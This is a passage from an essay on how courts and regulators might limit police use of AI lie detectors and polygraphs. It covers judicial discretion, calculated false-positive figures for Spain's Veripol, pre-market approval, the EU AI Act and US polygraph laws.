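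Letting judges decide case by case has the widest support, and the dispute over Rule 707 is largely about whether they need a new rule to do so. This approach could let a judge admit a good recognition test but exclude a face-scoring app. But judges rule only on what a party brings to court, so a failed test can still affect a plea bargain, which is how most American convictions come about.

British and Indian law come close to restricting the polygraph to investigations, but American experience with facial recognition shows that a tool restricted in this way can still affect the evidence at trial. Afroze describes courts treating a computer's match as a mere lead that a detective then "confirmed", although the detective was looking at a face the computer had already picked. The courts never tested the software's reliability, because the evidence was officially the detective's. Much the same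 would happen if an officer questioned a witness harder after a "deceptive" flag and then testified that she seemed evasive. A confession made after a failed test can also be admitted, as Jeffrey Deskovic's was.

The volume of cases makes this worse. The table shows calculated results for different detectors on the 49,702 complaints that Spanish police ran through Veripol in 2019, assuming the official share of one false report in 25 is right. These are not Veripol's own results.

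| Detector | Honest complainants flagged | False reports flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average text detector (74.4% accurate for lies and truths alike) | about 12,200 | about 1,480 |
| 60% detection rate, 2.5% false positive rate | about 1,190 | about 1,190 |
| 60% detection rate, 1.5% false positive rate | about 720 | about 1,190 |

A rule that kept every one of these flags out of court would have done nothing for the 12,200.

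Requiring approval before sale would help them by controlling which detectors the police can buy. The law professor Henry Greely and the neuroethicist Judy Illes proposed this in 2007, when companies were starting to sell lie detection by brain scan. They wanted to forbid any use of new methods outside research until the developer had shown a regulator that they were safe and effective, much as drug companies must. The regulator could set a maximum false positive rate for a stated purpose, which is the difference between the first and last rows of the table. The EU's rules for high-risk systems also apply before sale, but they lack the proposal's central feature, an outside body that can refuse a product because it doesn't work well enough.

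The comparison with medicines also shows a possible gap in the proposal. Doctors prescribe approved drugs for purposes that the regulator never assessed, and a police force could likewise use a detector approved for screening job applicants to interview suspects. General-purpose chatbots create a bigger gap. Nobody would withdraw them from sale just because people can ask them whether a witness is lying, so the regulator would have to control uses as well as products.

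European Digital Rights, Access Now and other campaign groups pressed the EU to ban AI lie detectors in migration control, arguing that no safeguard could make them compatible with the rights of people at a border. The EU did not adopt that ban. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to police and border authorities, but the final AI Act limited it to workplaces and education.

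The usual objection to a ban is that it would also stop a detector that worked, including one that might clear an innocent suspect. A ban could exempt research and come up for review, which would make it nearly the same as Greely and Illes's proposal. An existing US law could serve as a model for the wording. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors on their staff, and it defined lie detectors by function, to include any similar device used to give an opinion about a person's honesty. That definition would plausibly cover a face-scoring app, which nobody had imagined at the time. Congress exempted government employers, however, so the police can still test their own recruits.

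Any ban on police use can be enforced only if someone notices a breach. A suspect can't object to software that scored his recorded interview if nobody tells him about it, so a duty to log and disclose every use is almost as important as the ban. Once it applies, the EU's logging rule would require the record but wouldn't guarantee that the defence sees it.

American law has one narrow rule that applies to police investigations. Since the mid-2000s, states that want certain federal grants for combating violence against women have had to ensure that police and prosecutors don't require a sexual offence complainant to take a polygraph, or any other "truth telling device", as a condition of investigating. A refusal can't stop the case either. The rule works without anyone measuring the test's error rate, because police can't use the test to decide whether to investigate. It doesn't protect robbery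 victims or suspects, and it was written for devices that can only test people who agree to it.
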